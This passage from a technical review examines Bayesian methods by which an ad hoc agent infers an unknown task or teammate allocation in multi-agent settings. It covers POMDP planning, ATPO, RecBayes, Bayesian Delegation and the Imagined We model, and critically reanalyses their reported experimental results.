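According to Melo and Sardinha, the POMDP agent does better because in the early rounds it tries to determine the task and drives its teammate towards the better pair of purchases. With one-step memory, the agent can't have determined the task this way, because the teammate's replies are the same for both jobs and so its belief stays at 50%. The first round doesn't help, because with no history every action has the same estimated value and the model gives the same prediction for both jobs.

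The score is also too high for an agent that doesn't know which job it has, if the two jobs came up equally often. Such an agent would behave the same way in both jobs. No pair of purchases earns more than $5 a round when averaged over the two jobs, so the agent could average at most $500 over 100 rounds.

A plausible explanation is that the job was the same in most or all of the trials. Melo and Sardinha use the desktop job in their worked example and don't say how they chose the job for the trials. At a 50% belief, the planner values the four coordinated pairs equally. If it broke the tie in favor of motherboards, it would have had the right job every time without inferring anything. An agent that always bought motherboards from A would average about 587 in the desktop job. The spread of the results fits this explanation. An even mix of trials at $6 and $4 a round would have a standard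 deviation of about 100, and the online learner's was 112. The POMDP agent's was only 36, so nearly all its trials must have ended up at $6.

Longer memory does make it possible to infer the job, but only after one pair of purchases. If a teammate with two-step memory has just seen the newcomer buy a panel from B and a motherboard from B, it treats those two purchases as equally likely next time. Its best reply is then a motherboard if the newcomer's job is monitors and a panel if it is desktops, and each is better than the alternative by an average of $1. The teammate's next purchase would therefore show which job the newcomer has.

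However, learning the job is expensive. Switching parts makes both agents buy the same part for a round, which costs the company about $24 compared with staying coordinated. In the next round the newcomer must choose before it sees the revealing reply, which costs another $11.50 on average. After that, knowing the job is worth $1 a round on average, because the newcomer would have been right half the time anyway. Over 100 rounds, that recovers the cost. But the planner used a discount factor of 0.95, so it valued each round's payoff 5% less than the previous round's. With that discount, the knowledge is worth only about $18, which is less than it costs to get. The POMDP agent's payoff was 571 with either one-step or two-step memory, so there is no sign that it used the extra information.

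The POMDP agent also beat the planner that knew the task, which is strange. Melo and Sardinha attribute this to the discount factor too. In their account, moving the teammate to the better pair costs money immediately, and the informed planner doesn't do it because it discounts the later gains too heavily for them to outweigh that cost.

A team can lose payoff while one agent leads another to a better action. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies an agent that knows the task and wants to move a best-responding teammate from a familiar pair of actions to the best one. In one example, the familiar pair earns 25 and the best earns 40. If the teammate remembers one action, jumping straight to the best action earns a total of 55 less than earning 40 from the start, while going through an intermediate action earns 52 less. If the teammate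 remembers three actions, the agent has to repeat each new action until the teammate changes its reply. The loss then rises to 95 for the direct jump and 106 for the intermediate route, so the direct jump is better.

But in the computer example, an agent that knows its job doesn't need to lead its teammate. The teammate has no habits when the agent arrives, so the agent can buy the right part from the first round and earn $6 a round from the second. That would total about 586, well above the reported 523. Even if the trials began in the wrong job, switching would be worthwhile with one-step memory, because it would cost $20 or $23 once, depending on the supplier, and the extra $2 a round afterwards would be worth $38 after discounting.

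The informed planner's score rose from 523 to 541 as memory got longer, which is evidence against discounting as the reason an agent stays in the wrong job. With three-step memory, a direct switch takes two bad rounds and costs $39 to $45, more than the discounted gain of $36. If discounting were the reason, the planner should have done worse with longer memory.

Other details suggest that the program Melo and Sardinha tested differed from the one they describe. In their worked example, the newcomer buys a panel from B in the first round and its teammate buys a panel from A. The newcomer then correctly predicts that its teammate will buy a motherboard from B, but buys a motherboard itself, because the rule responds to the teammate's last purchase, not the predicted one. With one-step memory, both agents would switch back to panels in the third round and repeat this forever, losing more than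 $20 a round. The online learner averaged about $5 a round, so this can't be what usually happened. With one-step memory, the agents should also make prediction errors only in the first round, for an average prediction loss of 0.75, but the reported losses were about twice that.

The example also contradicts the second theorem. With one-step memory, a planner that knows the job can earn $6 a round in either job, while one that doesn't know averages at most $5 across the two, so its shortfall can't go to zero in both. The proof assumes that any history that is possible when the newcomer knows the task is also possible when it doesn't. This is true of the teammate's actions but not of the newcomer's own, because a planner that has settled on panels will never produce the history of one that buys motherboards. The theorem's argument about prediction still holds, but it doesn't guarantee the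 payoff.

### Random games

Melo and Sardinha tested how the number of possible tasks affects the algorithms' performance, using random payoff tables with entries between −300 and 500. Two agents had two actions each, the teammate had two-step memory, and the hypothesis set contained between 5 and 50 tasks. They found no clear trend in payoff as the number of tasks grew. The POMDP agent did slightly better than the online learner, and both did better than the reinforcement learner, even though only the reinforcement learner received payoffs.

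The games in this experiment were too small to show that the methods can handle many tasks. A teammate with two actions and two-step memory can follow only six different patterns of best response, not counting ties. The fifty tasks therefore fall into at most six groups, and no amount of watching can separate the tasks within a group. The experiment does support a weaker but useful conclusion, that adding tasks that predict similar behavior does little harm.

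Planning time for the POMDP grew only modestly with the number of tasks, but quickly became unmanageable as Melo and Sardinha added actions or agents. They could compare the POMDP with the online learner only in games with up to four actions per agent, or up to five agents with two actions each. With 50 actions per agent and two-step memory, there would be more than six million histories. The online learner does no planning in advance, so they could test it on the larger games. They recommend it as a reasonable compromise when solving the POMDP takes too much computation.

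### Chasing prey before the task is clear

Ribeiro describes this approach as tailored to one-shot games, in which actions don't change the environment, but Melo and Sardinha did try the online learner in one changing environment, a version of the pursuit problem. Two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey on a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges connect. A capture counted only if the predators stood in one particular arrangement with the prey between them. The newcomer didn't know which of four possible arrangements was correct.

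They first solved the problem separately for each arrangement. This gave every pair of moves a long-term value in every position, so they could treat each position as its own matrix game and use the same experts as before. The teammate chose its moves using the values for the true arrangement.

Most moves were weak evidence of which arrangement was correct, because a predator far from the prey has to approach it in any case. The four experts therefore often make similar predictions until the predators get close. An earlier ad hoc agent that already knew the correct arrangement, and only had to infer its teammate's behavior, captured the prey sooner and earned more, but the difference in average capture time was less than 15 steps and not statistically significant. The reinforcement learner was much slower than either agent.

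The overlap that hides the task also makes knowing it less urgent. While the teammate is approaching the prey, the newcomer's best move is usually to approach it too, so a wrong guess about the final arrangement does no harm yet. The computer example has no such period, because the newcomer must choose a part in the first round. In both experiments, the newcomer also sees every action its teammate takes. Later Bayesian methods such as ATPO, from *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), remove this assumption.

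## Inferring the task from a partial view

So far, the newcomer could see everything the cook did. But when it works at the counter, it often has its back to the cook, and a robot's sensors may cover only part of a room. The newcomer might notice only that the onion basket is emptier than it was a minute ago. The missing onions are still evidence about the dish, because a cook making soup is more likely to have taken one.

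Ribeiro and collaborators developed three methods for this situation, each needing less information than the last. In BOPA (2021), the newcomer sees the state of the world but not its teammates' actions. In ATPO (2022 and 2023), it sees only part of the state, and unreliably. RecBayes (2025, with a published version in 2026) gives the newcomer the same limited view as ATPO but works in much larger worlds. In all three, the newcomer receives no reward signal after it joins the team.

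### When only the actions are hidden

A newcomer that can't see an action can still see its result. For each task, it needs the probability that the world would change in the way it did. Let x be the old state, x′ the new one, u the newcomer's own action and *a* the teammate's hidden action. Then

P(x′ | x, u, τ) = Σ P(a | x, τ) × P(x′ | x, u, a)

The sum runs over every action the teammate might have taken. P(a | x, τ) is the same teammate model as before, now used to help predict the next state, x′. BOPA uses P(x′ | x, u, τ) as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the rest of the update is unchanged.

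A newcomer who can't see a teammate's actions can often infer them from what changes. If the cook was at the sink and is now at the stove, the newcomer knows the cook walked there. Ribeiro tested BOPA on a small grid where two agents must press two buttons at the same time, and the newcomer doesn't know which of three layouts the buttons have. On a five-by-five grid with an efficient teammate, BOPA needed an average of 5.8 steps, compared with 5.3 for an agent that knew the layout.

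The teammate model matters more. With a teammate that skipped 30% of its moves, BOPA took 8.5 steps and the informed agent took 6.7. These rose to 169 and 86 when the teammate moved at random. Random moves contain no information about the buttons, but they can still shift a newcomer's belief if its teammate model treats them as purposeful.

### ATPO, step by step

*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATPO (ad hoc teamwork under partial observability). The newcomer has to infer both the task and the current state of the world, and what it believes about one affects what it should believe about the other.

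Before the newcomer joins, the designer writes a separate POMDP for each task in the hypothesis set, with the teammates' policy included in the transition probabilities, as in BOPA. If the teammates' behavior is also unknown, the designer writes one POMDP for each combination of task and behavior. A solver (again Perseus) then computes a policy for each POMDP as if the newcomer knew that model was correct.

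Once the newcomer has joined, it repeats four steps:

1. Choose an action by mixing the policies for the different tasks, weighting each by the current belief in its task.
2. Receive an observation, which may be incomplete or wrong.
3. Multiply the belief in each task by the probability of that observation under the task's POMDP, and rescale.
4. Inside each POMDP, update a second belief about the state of the world.

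In symbols, with z for the observation and c_τ(x) for the probability of state x if the task is τ, the third step is

b_new(τ) = b_old(τ) × Σ P(z | x′, u, τ) × P(x′ | x, u, τ) × c_τ(x) ÷ Z

The sum covers every pair of old and new states.

Suppose the newcomer can't see the cook and can only glance at the onion basket. From a glance, it judges correctly 80% of the time whether an onion is missing. As before, the cook goes for an onion 88% of the time when making soup and 27% when making salad. The newcomer glances at the basket and thinks an onion is missing.

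- Likelihood under soup: 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.73
- Likelihood under salad: 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.36
- New belief in soup, starting from 50%: 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.36) = 0.67

The belief would have risen to 0.77 with a clear view of the cook. The poor view weakened the evidence but left most of it intact.

The example also shows why the agent needs a separate belief about the state for each task. If the dish is soup, the probability that the onion has gone is 97%, because the cook probably wanted it. If the dish is salad, the same glance is much more likely to have been a mistake, and the probability is only 60%.

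The newcomer now follows its soup policy with probability 67% and its salad policy with probability 33%. If the soup policy would heat stock and the salad policy would wash lettuce, the newcomer heats stock two times in three and otherwise washes lettuce. This mixture is a poor hedge because the newcomer will chop tomatoes, which are useful for both dishes, only if one of the two policies would.

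Unlike Melo and Sardinha's POMDP, ATPO can't take into account what an action would reveal about the task, because each of its policies is computed as if the task were already known. But it solves several smaller problems instead of one large one, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of tasks.

### What the loss bound guarantees

ATPO has a bound on its total loss, where an action's loss is how much less long-run reward it yields than the best action for the true task. This bound is more useful than Melo and Sardinha's regret bound, which counted wrong predictions.

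The bound compares ATPO with an agent that mixes the same policies in fixed proportions, such as one that puts all its weight on the true task. ATPO's extra loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first grows more slowly than the number of steps, and the second adds up how far ATPO's belief was from those fixed proportions at each step. The constants Ribeiro and colleagues give don't follow from their proof, but a corrected bound has the same two parts.

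The strength of the guarantee depends on the second term. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero if the belief settles quickly on the true task, but the bound guarantees very little if the belief settles slowly or on the wrong task. The theorem therefore shows that accurate beliefs lead to good actions, and experiments are needed to show that the beliefs become accurate.

### What a limited view costs

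*Making Friends in the Dark* tested ATPO on 70 POMDPs from 11 domains. In one domain, two agents on an open five-by-five grid must reach two goal cells, and each task puts the goals in different places. The newcomer can't see the goals or its own position. It sees only whether each adjacent cell contains its teammate, a wall or nothing, and it misses things 20% of the time. It can learn about the goals only from glimpses of its teammate.

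The pursuit domain resembles Melo and Sardinha's, and each task is a different pair of sides from which the two agents must trap the prey. Five other domains are maps of buildings with walls, where the agents must reach two exits. In all six domains, the team loses a point for every step and earns 100 for finishing, so a score of 87 means the team took about 13 steps.

The table covers the five domains where only the task was unknown and knowing it made a clear difference. Each score is an average over 32 trials.

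| Domain | Knows task, full view | Knows task, partial view | Infers task, full view (BOPA) | Infers task, partial view (ATPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 95.6 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| Pursuit | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 82.6 |
| ISR building | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 82.6 |
| Pentagon building | 91.0 | 90.6 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| CIT building | 86.2 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 75.7 |

Either handicap alone usually lowers the score only a little. Together they lower it by 9 to 11 points in every row, more than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because a limited view hides the teammate's movements as well as the newcomer's surroundings, so the newcomer takes longer to work out the task.

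On average across all the domains, the true model became the most likely after about five steps, and its probability reached about 70% after ten steps and about 90% after twenty. This is quick, but ATPO's team usually finished in about 13 steps on the open grid and 17 in pursuit, so the newcomer did much of its work while still unsure which model was correct.

A program that picked one of the library's policies at random at every step did about as well as ATPO in four of the eleven domains, so good scores in those domains aren't evidence that ATPO inferred the task. One of the four is an abandoned power plant where a human is either exploring rooms or cleaning up toxic waste. The two jobs need different descriptions of the world, which ATPO, unlike BOPA, can handle, but ATPO scored 94.8 there and random picking scored 93.8.

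In pursuit, picking a policy at random did about 40 points worse than knowing the right one when the task was unknown, but less than 6 points worse when only the teammate's behavior was unknown. The program had four policies to choose from in the first case and two in the second, but that alone would hardly explain a sevenfold difference. Misjudging the task seems to hurt performance more than misjudging the teammate. The 2022 pursuit experiment fits this pattern. Its three "tasks" were really three styles of teammate, and Ribeiro and colleagues found almost no difference between ATPO and an agent that knew which style it faced.

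Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players make soup, is the least informative domain because neither the 2022 nor the 2023 version tests whether ATPO can infer a task from a partial view. The newcomer can see the whole state, and the "tasks" are again types of teammate, all making soup. In the 2022 version, ATPO cooked about as many soups as an agent that knew its teammate's type, and identified the type in under ten steps. In the 2023 version, it scored 25.3, compared with 27.9 for random picking and 39.0 for the agent that knew the type. The scores varied so much between trials that none of these gaps is strong evidence of a real difference.

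ATPO is limited in practice because someone has to write tables giving the probability of every transition and observation for every task. The largest domain had 4,831 states, and the solver needed almost 12 hours for each of that domain's POMDPs.

### Replacing the tables with a classifier

RecBayes learns from experience the policies and probabilities that ATPO calculates from tables. Before joining a team, the newcomer practises with every combination of team and task on its list. It learns a policy for each by trial and error and records its own observations and actions. A recurrent neural network, as in GRNet, then learns to identify the combination from such a record. When the newcomer joins an unknown team, the network outputs a probability for every combination after each step. The newcomer mixes its learned policies according to those probabilities, as in ATPO.

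The network needs no hand-written model of the world and never receives the full state or a teammate's action, even in training. This let Ribeiro and colleagues test worlds with up to 970,200 states. The newcomer saw only a five-by-five window around itself, which could show up to 2^125 different observations.

The newcomer can identify only combinations of team and task that it has already trained with, and it needs rewards during that training. Ribeiro's thesis, which calls the method ATLPO, gives each combination 30,000 steps of training. After that much training, the teammates aren't really strangers, although the newcomer doesn't know which of them it will meet.

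RecBayes's training data may also teach the network to mistakenly infer the task from the newcomer's own actions. In ATPO, these actions are not evidence about the task, because the newcomer would have chosen them with the same probability whichever task was true. In RecBayes's training data, however, the newcomer is practising for a particular task, so it mostly heats stock in the records labeled "soup". A network trained on these records could treat the newcomer's own decision to heat stock as a sign that the dish is soup. The experiments don't test for this.

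### Easier to identify, costlier to get wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues used two domains. In predator-prey, a team has to surround moving prey, and in level-based foraging, it has to gather apples that a single agent may not be strong enough to pick. Each of the four tasks either assigns every team member a side from which to approach the target or leaves the sides open. Each of the three teams has its own strategy, such as heading straight for the nearest target or planning a path around teammates.

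The network identified tasks faster and more confidently than it identified teams, even though it had more tasks to choose from. By the end of the episodes, it had identified every combination correctly. Yet RecBayes helped least in task identification. Ribeiro and colleagues score each agent on a scale where 0 is an agent that moves at random and 1 is an original member of the team, and they call scores above 0.90 near optimal. They tested one version with policies from model-free learning and another with policies from model-based learning, which also learns to predict the world. Three of the 24 scores fell below 0.90, all for task identification in the larger worlds.

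The scale makes these results look better than they are. The table gives the average number of steps needed in the larger predator-prey world, with RecBayes's scores in brackets.

| Unknown | Original teammate | Told the answer, model-free | RecBayes, model-free | Told the answer, model-based | RecBayes, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 12 | 18 | 79 (0.85) | 16 | 59 (0.89) |
| Team | 42 | 32 | 33 (1.04) | 20 | 19 (1.10) |
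| Both | 25 | 25 | 26 (0.99) | 18 | 34 (0.97) |

RecBayes scored 0.85 but took 79 steps, compared with 12 for an original teammate and 18 for an agent that knew the task. The score makes this gap look small because it is measured against a random agent that took 458 steps. On this scale, a newcomer could take 56 steps and still count as near optimal.

RecBayes's score for task identification depends heavily on the random baseline. For the smaller predator-prey world, Ribeiro's thesis and the later papers both report 21 steps for model-free RecBayes, but the thesis reports 51 steps for the random agent and the later papers report 271. With the thesis baseline, the score there would be about 0.71 instead of 0.95.

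Scores above 1 for team identification are misleading for a different reason. The thesis shows that one of the three original teams plays badly. In the smaller predator-prey world, that team took 28.5 steps with all its own members and about 15 when a trained newcomer replaced one of them.

A fairer comparison for RecBayes is with an agent that uses the same learned policies but knows which one to follow. Two domains, two sizes and two kinds of policy give eight such comparisons for tasks and eight for teams. Not knowing the task made the newcomer between 1.6 and 4.5 times slower, while not knowing the team made it at most 1.7 times slower, and usually much less. In seven of the eight pairs, not knowing the task slowed it more.

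This is probably because a newcomer that infers the wrong task goes to the wrong side of the prey, and the team can't finish until it moves. A newcomer that misjudges its teammates' strategy may still go to the correct side, but by a clumsy route. Tasks would also be easier to identify than strategies, since teammates with different tasks head for different sides and soon look different.

The 2026 version gives a similar explanation, that early uncertainty about the task leads more directly to bad actions. In the 2025 preprint, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote only that the results seemed to suggest that certainty about the task matters more. The 2026 wording is firmer, but the evidence is no stronger, because the figures in the two result tables did not change.

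There is also good reason to doubt that the 79-step average shows how much task uncertainty slows RecBayes. The spread around that average is ±186, so a few very long episodes must have raised it. And when both the task and the team were unknown, RecBayes took only 26 steps. That test appears to combine the same four task situations and three team situations, because combining the original teams' averages gives exactly the reported 25.02. Combining RecBayes's averages in the same way would give 59 steps, so it did much better than its separate results predict, even though it had to distinguish seven possibilities instead of three or four. One badly trained network could explain this, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

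The experiments also don't separate the delay caused by uncertainty from the delay caused by mixing policies. A newcomer unsure which side of the prey to take may step towards one and then back towards the other. Ribeiro and colleagues don't test a newcomer that follows only the policy for the most likely task, so some of the delay may come from how RecBayes acts on its beliefs.

### Known tasks and informed teammates

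All three methods assume that the true task, combined with the way these teammates pursue it, is on the newcomer's list. The newcomer's beliefs always add up to 100% over that list, so it can become confident in a wrong task if the right one is missing. Longer lists are also harder to use. On the open grid, ATPO's performance declined slightly as its list grew from 2 models to 32, though it stayed more than 70% of the way from random play to play with full knowledge.

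These methods also assume that the teammates know the task, as Ribeiro and colleagues state explicitly for ATPO. A teammate's movements are evidence about the task because the teammate knows what it is. If two newcomers joined the same kitchen, each might mistake the other's tentative first steps for those of someone who knew the dish, and both could settle on making soup without any evidence from the cook.

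The 2026 version of RecBayes acknowledges that human teammates, unlike the scripted ones in these experiments, don't come in a fixed set of known types. It also acknowledges that training the classifier for them would require recording real people at work. Ribeiro and colleagues call tests with human participants the most pressing next step.

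## Teams that divide the work or do not share one goal

Suppose a newcomer joins two cooks, one washing lettuce and the other going to the onions. The cooks may be dividing the work on a salad that includes onion, or they may be making two different dishes.

A newcomer that interprets each cook's actions as if that cook were working alone will get this wrong. With the earlier numbers and β at 1, the two trips move it from an even start to a 65% belief in salad. But if somebody is already washing the lettuce, a second cook making salad has little reason to go there too, and might go to the onions 80% of the time instead of 27%. The trip to the onions is then hardly evidence of soup, and the belief in salad should be about 85%.

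The newcomer therefore needs the probability of what both cooks did, taken together. Let g be an allocation, a list of who is doing which part of the work. Leaving out the history for brevity,

P(a_1, a_2 | τ) = Σ P(g | τ) × P(a_1 | g) × P(a_2 | g)

The sum runs over every allocation, and there can be many. Three agents and five sub-tasks give 5³, or 125, allocations for one dish alone.

### Who is doing what

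*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2020) isolates the allocation problem. Its agents all know the recipe and see the whole kitchen, but they can't talk and don't know which sub-task anyone else has taken up. Using Bayesian Delegation, each agent maintains a belief over all possible allocations of sub-tasks to the team, including itself, and updates that belief by inverse planning.

Suppose a cook and a newcomer have one tomato and one lettuce to chop. They can split the vegetables in two ways, both work on the tomato, or both work on the lettuce. The method's starting beliefs favor faster allocations and exclude sub-tasks that can't start yet, such as plating an unchopped tomato. With two knives in reach, splitting up is faster, so suppose each split has a starting probability of 30% and each joint effort 20%. Suppose also that an agent steps towards the vegetable it is working on 80% of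 the time and towards the other 20% of the time.

In the first step the cook heads for the tomato, while the newcomer makes a move that suits either vegetable. In the second, the cook keeps going and the newcomer heads for the lettuce.

| Allocation | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook on tomato, newcomer on lettuce | 30% | 48% | 82% |
| Both on tomato | 20% | 32% | 14% |
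| Cook on lettuce, newcomer on tomato | 30% | 12% | 1% |
| Both on lettuce | 20% | 8% | 3% |

The newcomer always acts on the most likely allocation, so it goes for the lettuce. The method then treats that trip as evidence too, because it uses only what an onlooker could see and ignores the newcomer's private intentions. A cook running the same calculation will usually reach nearly the same belief, so the two agree on a division of labor without speaking.

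If the only knife is now on the newcomer's side of a long counter and the tomato is on the cook's side, neither can chop the tomato alone. The splits might therefore start at 10% each and the joint efforts at 40% each. The cook's first step towards the tomato then makes "both on tomato" the most likely allocation, at 64%, and the newcomer should go to the counter to receive it. For a joint effort, the method plans as if a single controller moved both agents, and the newcomer carries out its own half of that plan. When the agents split up, the method predicts the other agent's route and plans the newcomer's route around it.

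Wang and colleagues ran the method in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, stopping each run after 100 steps, and compared it with four simpler agents. The table gives the average number of steps. In the first two columns, all the agents on a team are the same type. In the last column, each type is paired with each of the others.

| Agent | Two alike | Three alike | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
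| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same starting beliefs, never updates them | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Updates, but starts from equal beliefs | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

In pairs, most of the benefit came from the starting beliefs. An agent that learned nothing from its partner's behavior took only about two more steps, while one that learned but started from equal beliefs took 15 more. Learning mattered more in teams of three, where agents without it took about seven more steps. The two worst agents did badly largely because they can't plan to pass food across a counter, so they failed in the kitchen divided by one.

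The mixed pairs test ad hoc teamwork, and in them Bayesian Delegation's lead over the agent with equal starting beliefs was 0.6 steps, within the margin of error. The results show more clearly that one well-informed partner can be enough to make a pair faster. Two agents with equal starting beliefs took about 50 steps together, but a pair took 37 if one of them used Bayesian Delegation, and 38 if one had the good starting beliefs and never updated them. The partners were also not very different from one another, since all five types use the same list of sub-tasks and the same kind of planner.

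In a third experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two agents cooking and rated how likely each allocation was as the scene went on. In one scene, an agent puts a tomato down on the counter. The agent may be about to plate the tomato, or it may be freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, plating looks more likely. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs matched the average ratings better than those of the four other agents. Wang and colleagues stress that they never trained the model on human data, but they chose its rationality parameter, 1.3, to fit these ratings.

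The method also has trouble detecting when an agent has finished its share of a joint sub-task. An agent that has passed the lettuce over the counter should move on to the next sub-task, but it cannot detect that the rest is up to its partner.

### Filling the gap

*ATSIS* (Chen, Andrejczuk and colleagues, 2019) uses a cruder test. For each sub-task, the newcomer checks whether a teammate's last action was the best one available for that sub-task, assuming everything else stood still. If it was, the newcomer counts that sub-task among those the teammate may be doing. It then looks for a sub-task that nobody seems to be doing.

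The test domain is pursuit on a ten-by-ten grid, where four predators must occupy the four sides of a prey. If a predator's step is a best move towards both the north and the east side, the newcomer assigns a probability of 47.5% to each of those sides and 2.5% to each of the other two. The remaining 5% allows for detours, such as stepping around a teammate. The newcomer plans with a POMDP that takes into account both these beliefs and its own position. Covering one more side is worth 30 points, and being the best-placed predator for a side instead of the worst is worth 12.

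Chen and colleagues present this method as ad hoc teamwork without teammate models. It does not model each teammate's habits, but it assumes that teammates usually take the most direct action towards some sub-task, which is itself a simple teammate model. It also assumes that a teammate is equally likely to be on any sub-task at the next step, whatever it was doing before. Taken literally, this second assumption discards all evidence except each teammate's latest move.

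A simple model can still be better than a detailed one that is wrong. PLASTIC, an established method that plans with models of its teammates' behavior, did well when those models were right. Chen and colleagues then gave it a model of considerate predators, which leave the nearest side to whoever is farthest away, but paired it with greedy predators, which take the nearest free side. PLASTIC's agent waited for its teammates to make way, which they never did. Many of its episodes ran past 250 steps, and most of those never ended. In the episodes that finished within 250 steps, PLASTIC averaged 31 steps and ATSIS 27. When PLASTIC had to learn its teammates' behavior from scratch, it took well over a thousand steps of watching them to catch up.

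ATSIS had the opposite problem with teammates that really were considerate. If the prey stood still, the newcomer and a teammate could both step aside for each other, then both step back, over and over. This made 112 of 1,000 episodes run long, even though the newcomer planned its moves with an accurate model of its teammates. The deadlock was rare when the prey moved.

### Task, roles and language at once

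In both of those methods, the newcomer knows the overall task. In *Collaboration in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Grizou, Barrett and colleagues, 2016), it doesn't know the task, anyone's role or the team's language. Four predators on a seven-by-seven grid must trap the prey on one particular cell, and the newcomer replaces one of them. The target cell is the task, and the side of the prey that each predator guards is its role. In the harder version, predators see the prey only from one or two steps away, so they broadcast its position in a code that the newcomer doesn't know.

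The predators' behavior gives separate clues to the task and to the roles. A predator that stays north of the prey probably has the northern role. If it stands right next to the prey, the team is driving the prey south, and if it leaves a gap of one cell, the team wants the prey to move north. The gaps the predators leave therefore indicate the direction of the target cell.

To work out which code its teammates use, the newcomer decodes each message under every code on its list. If decoding two predators' messages with the same code gives different locations for the prey, that code is probably wrong.

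The newcomer considered 1,000 combinations of ten tasks, ten role assignments and ten codes. It updated their probabilities with Bayes' rule and used them to weight the matching policies, as ATPO does. It ruled out most combinations within about 20 steps of a 200-step run. Over 1,000 runs with a full view of the grid, where no code was needed, the team did about as well with the newcomer as with the original member. With a partial view, it did slightly worse, and about as well as a team with one member that understood the code but, like the newcomer, sent no messages.

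Matching the original team is limited evidence because, as Grizou and colleagues point out, that team's strategy is probably not optimal. A newcomer still unsure of its role could depart from it without doing worse. The early steps were also slow to compute because the newcomer had to evaluate every combination. The true combination was always among the candidates.

### When nobody was told the goal

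Sometimes there is no teammate who already knows the goal for the others to watch. For example, three hunters face several equally good prey, all faster than they are, so the hunters must chase the same one. They can't talk, and none of them has chosen which prey to chase.

Tang, Stacy and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, proposed that each hunter imagine a single mind, "We", that controls all the hunters, and keep its own belief about which prey "We" is pursuing. At each step, the hunter picks a prey at random, weighted by that belief, plans how the whole group should chase it, and carries out its own part of the plan. It then updates its belief based on everyone's actual moves, including its own.

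Suppose there are two prey, A and B, and every hunter starts at 50% for each. Two hunters head for A and one for B. If each hunter moves towards the group's prey 80% of the time, this pattern has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the group ("We") is after A and 0.032 if it is after B. All three hunters now put 80% on A, even the one that headed for B, because it counts its own move as only one of three. In the next step each picks A with 80% probability, so at least two head for A about nine times in ten. Once all three have headed for A in the same step, they are more than 99% sure that A is the group's prey.

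The hunters' belief in A becomes correct only because they act on it. Their first moves were random and carried no information about a correct answer. This is harmless in this game because either prey will do, but newcomers who mistook one another for informed members would settle on a dish in the same way, possibly the wrong one. *Interactive inference* (2022) gets a similar result with a different model, in which two agents must press the same button, red or blue. If neither has a strong preference, they settle on one by watching each other move.

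Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, compared the Imagined We model with people. Eleven groups of three students steered hunters on a screen to chase one, two or four prey, and the whole group scored a point whenever any hunter touched a prey. Simulated teams played the same game, some using the Imagined We and others made up of reward-sharing hunters, which were trained by trial and error with the same reward for everyone.

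With one prey, the two simulated teams were identical, because the Imagined We uses the reward-sharing hunters' single-prey policy to plan its chases. With more prey, the reward-sharing team's score fell steeply, while the Imagined We team's did not. The human teams did better with four prey than with one or two. Tang and colleagues also measured how long each touch lasted, because a long touch suggests the hunters had cornered the prey. Human teams had the largest share of long touches, followed by the Imagined We team and then the reward-sharing team.

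Entropy measured whether the hunters kept to one target. It is low when a team's touches concentrate on a single prey. With two prey, the Imagined We team was the most concentrated and the reward-sharing team the least. With four prey, the results section gives the reward-sharing team the lowest entropy, which would make it the most concentrated, but the paper's conclusions treat it as the least concentrated. One of the two is presumably a slip, so the two-prey result is safer to rely on.

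The comparison favors the Imagined We because the model assumes from the start that the group has exactly one goal, whereas the reward-sharing hunters had to learn that concentrating on one prey works better. The experiment therefore shows the value of assuming a shared goal when there is one. The assumption is also a limitation, because the model always sends all three hunters after the same prey. Tang and colleagues suggest that one reason people did better with four prey is that they may have noticed when two hunters could hold a prey and the third was free to go elsewhere. Bayesian Delegation can divide a team in that way, but it needs the recipe in advance.

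The 2022 study tested mixed teams by replacing one human in a recorded game with a simulated hunter. The recorded humans couldn't react, so the test measured only whether the hunter could follow a choice that others had already made. *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) used live players, and the Imagined We hunters could cooperate with them. Teams that mixed these hunters with humans performed much like all-human teams, but performance fell as reward-sharing hunters replaced more of the humans. A demonstration clip for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting* shows how one bad partner can break up a team. Two people chase the same prey while a reward-sharing hunter keeps chasing a different one. One of the people gives up, and all three end up chasing different prey.

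### When the goals differ

If the newcomer wants soup and the cook wants salad, helping the cook is not always right. The newcomer has to infer whether they share a task at all.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues give each agent its own set of rewarding goals. Some goals need two agents and others can be reached alone, and the joint ones always pay more. A goal is worthwhile for the newcomer if it is

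- one of the newcomer's own goals, and
- either a teammate's goal as well or achievable alone.

With full overlap, some teammate shares every one of the newcomer's goals. With partial overlap, teammates share some of them. With no overlap, they share none, so the newcomer can achieve only the goals it can reach alone.

In one of the two test environments, two agents move on a grid with a tile in each corner and one in the center. An agent scores 1 point at a corner if that corner is one of its goals and both agents go there. It scores 0.2 at the center, even if it goes alone. Agents can't leave a tile once they reach it, so the newcomer should go to a corner it wants if the chance that its teammate will join it there is above 20%, and otherwise go to the center. The other environment is a version of level-based foraging with apples, oranges and plums, some of which take two agents to pick.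 In both environments, the newcomer also sees a noisy signal of its teammate's goals.

An agent can go wrong in three ways here. It can pursue goals that would earn it nothing even if it reached them. It can over-collaborate by pursuing a joint goal that it wants but its teammate doesn't. Or it can under-collaborate by passing up a joint goal that both want.

The GRILL method relies on the fact that picking an apple takes the same movements whoever wants the apple. It first sorts the movements in recordings of other agents by goal, without being told what the goals are, and learns to imitate the movements for each. Then it learns by trial and error which goal to choose. A variant, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the teammate's next action.

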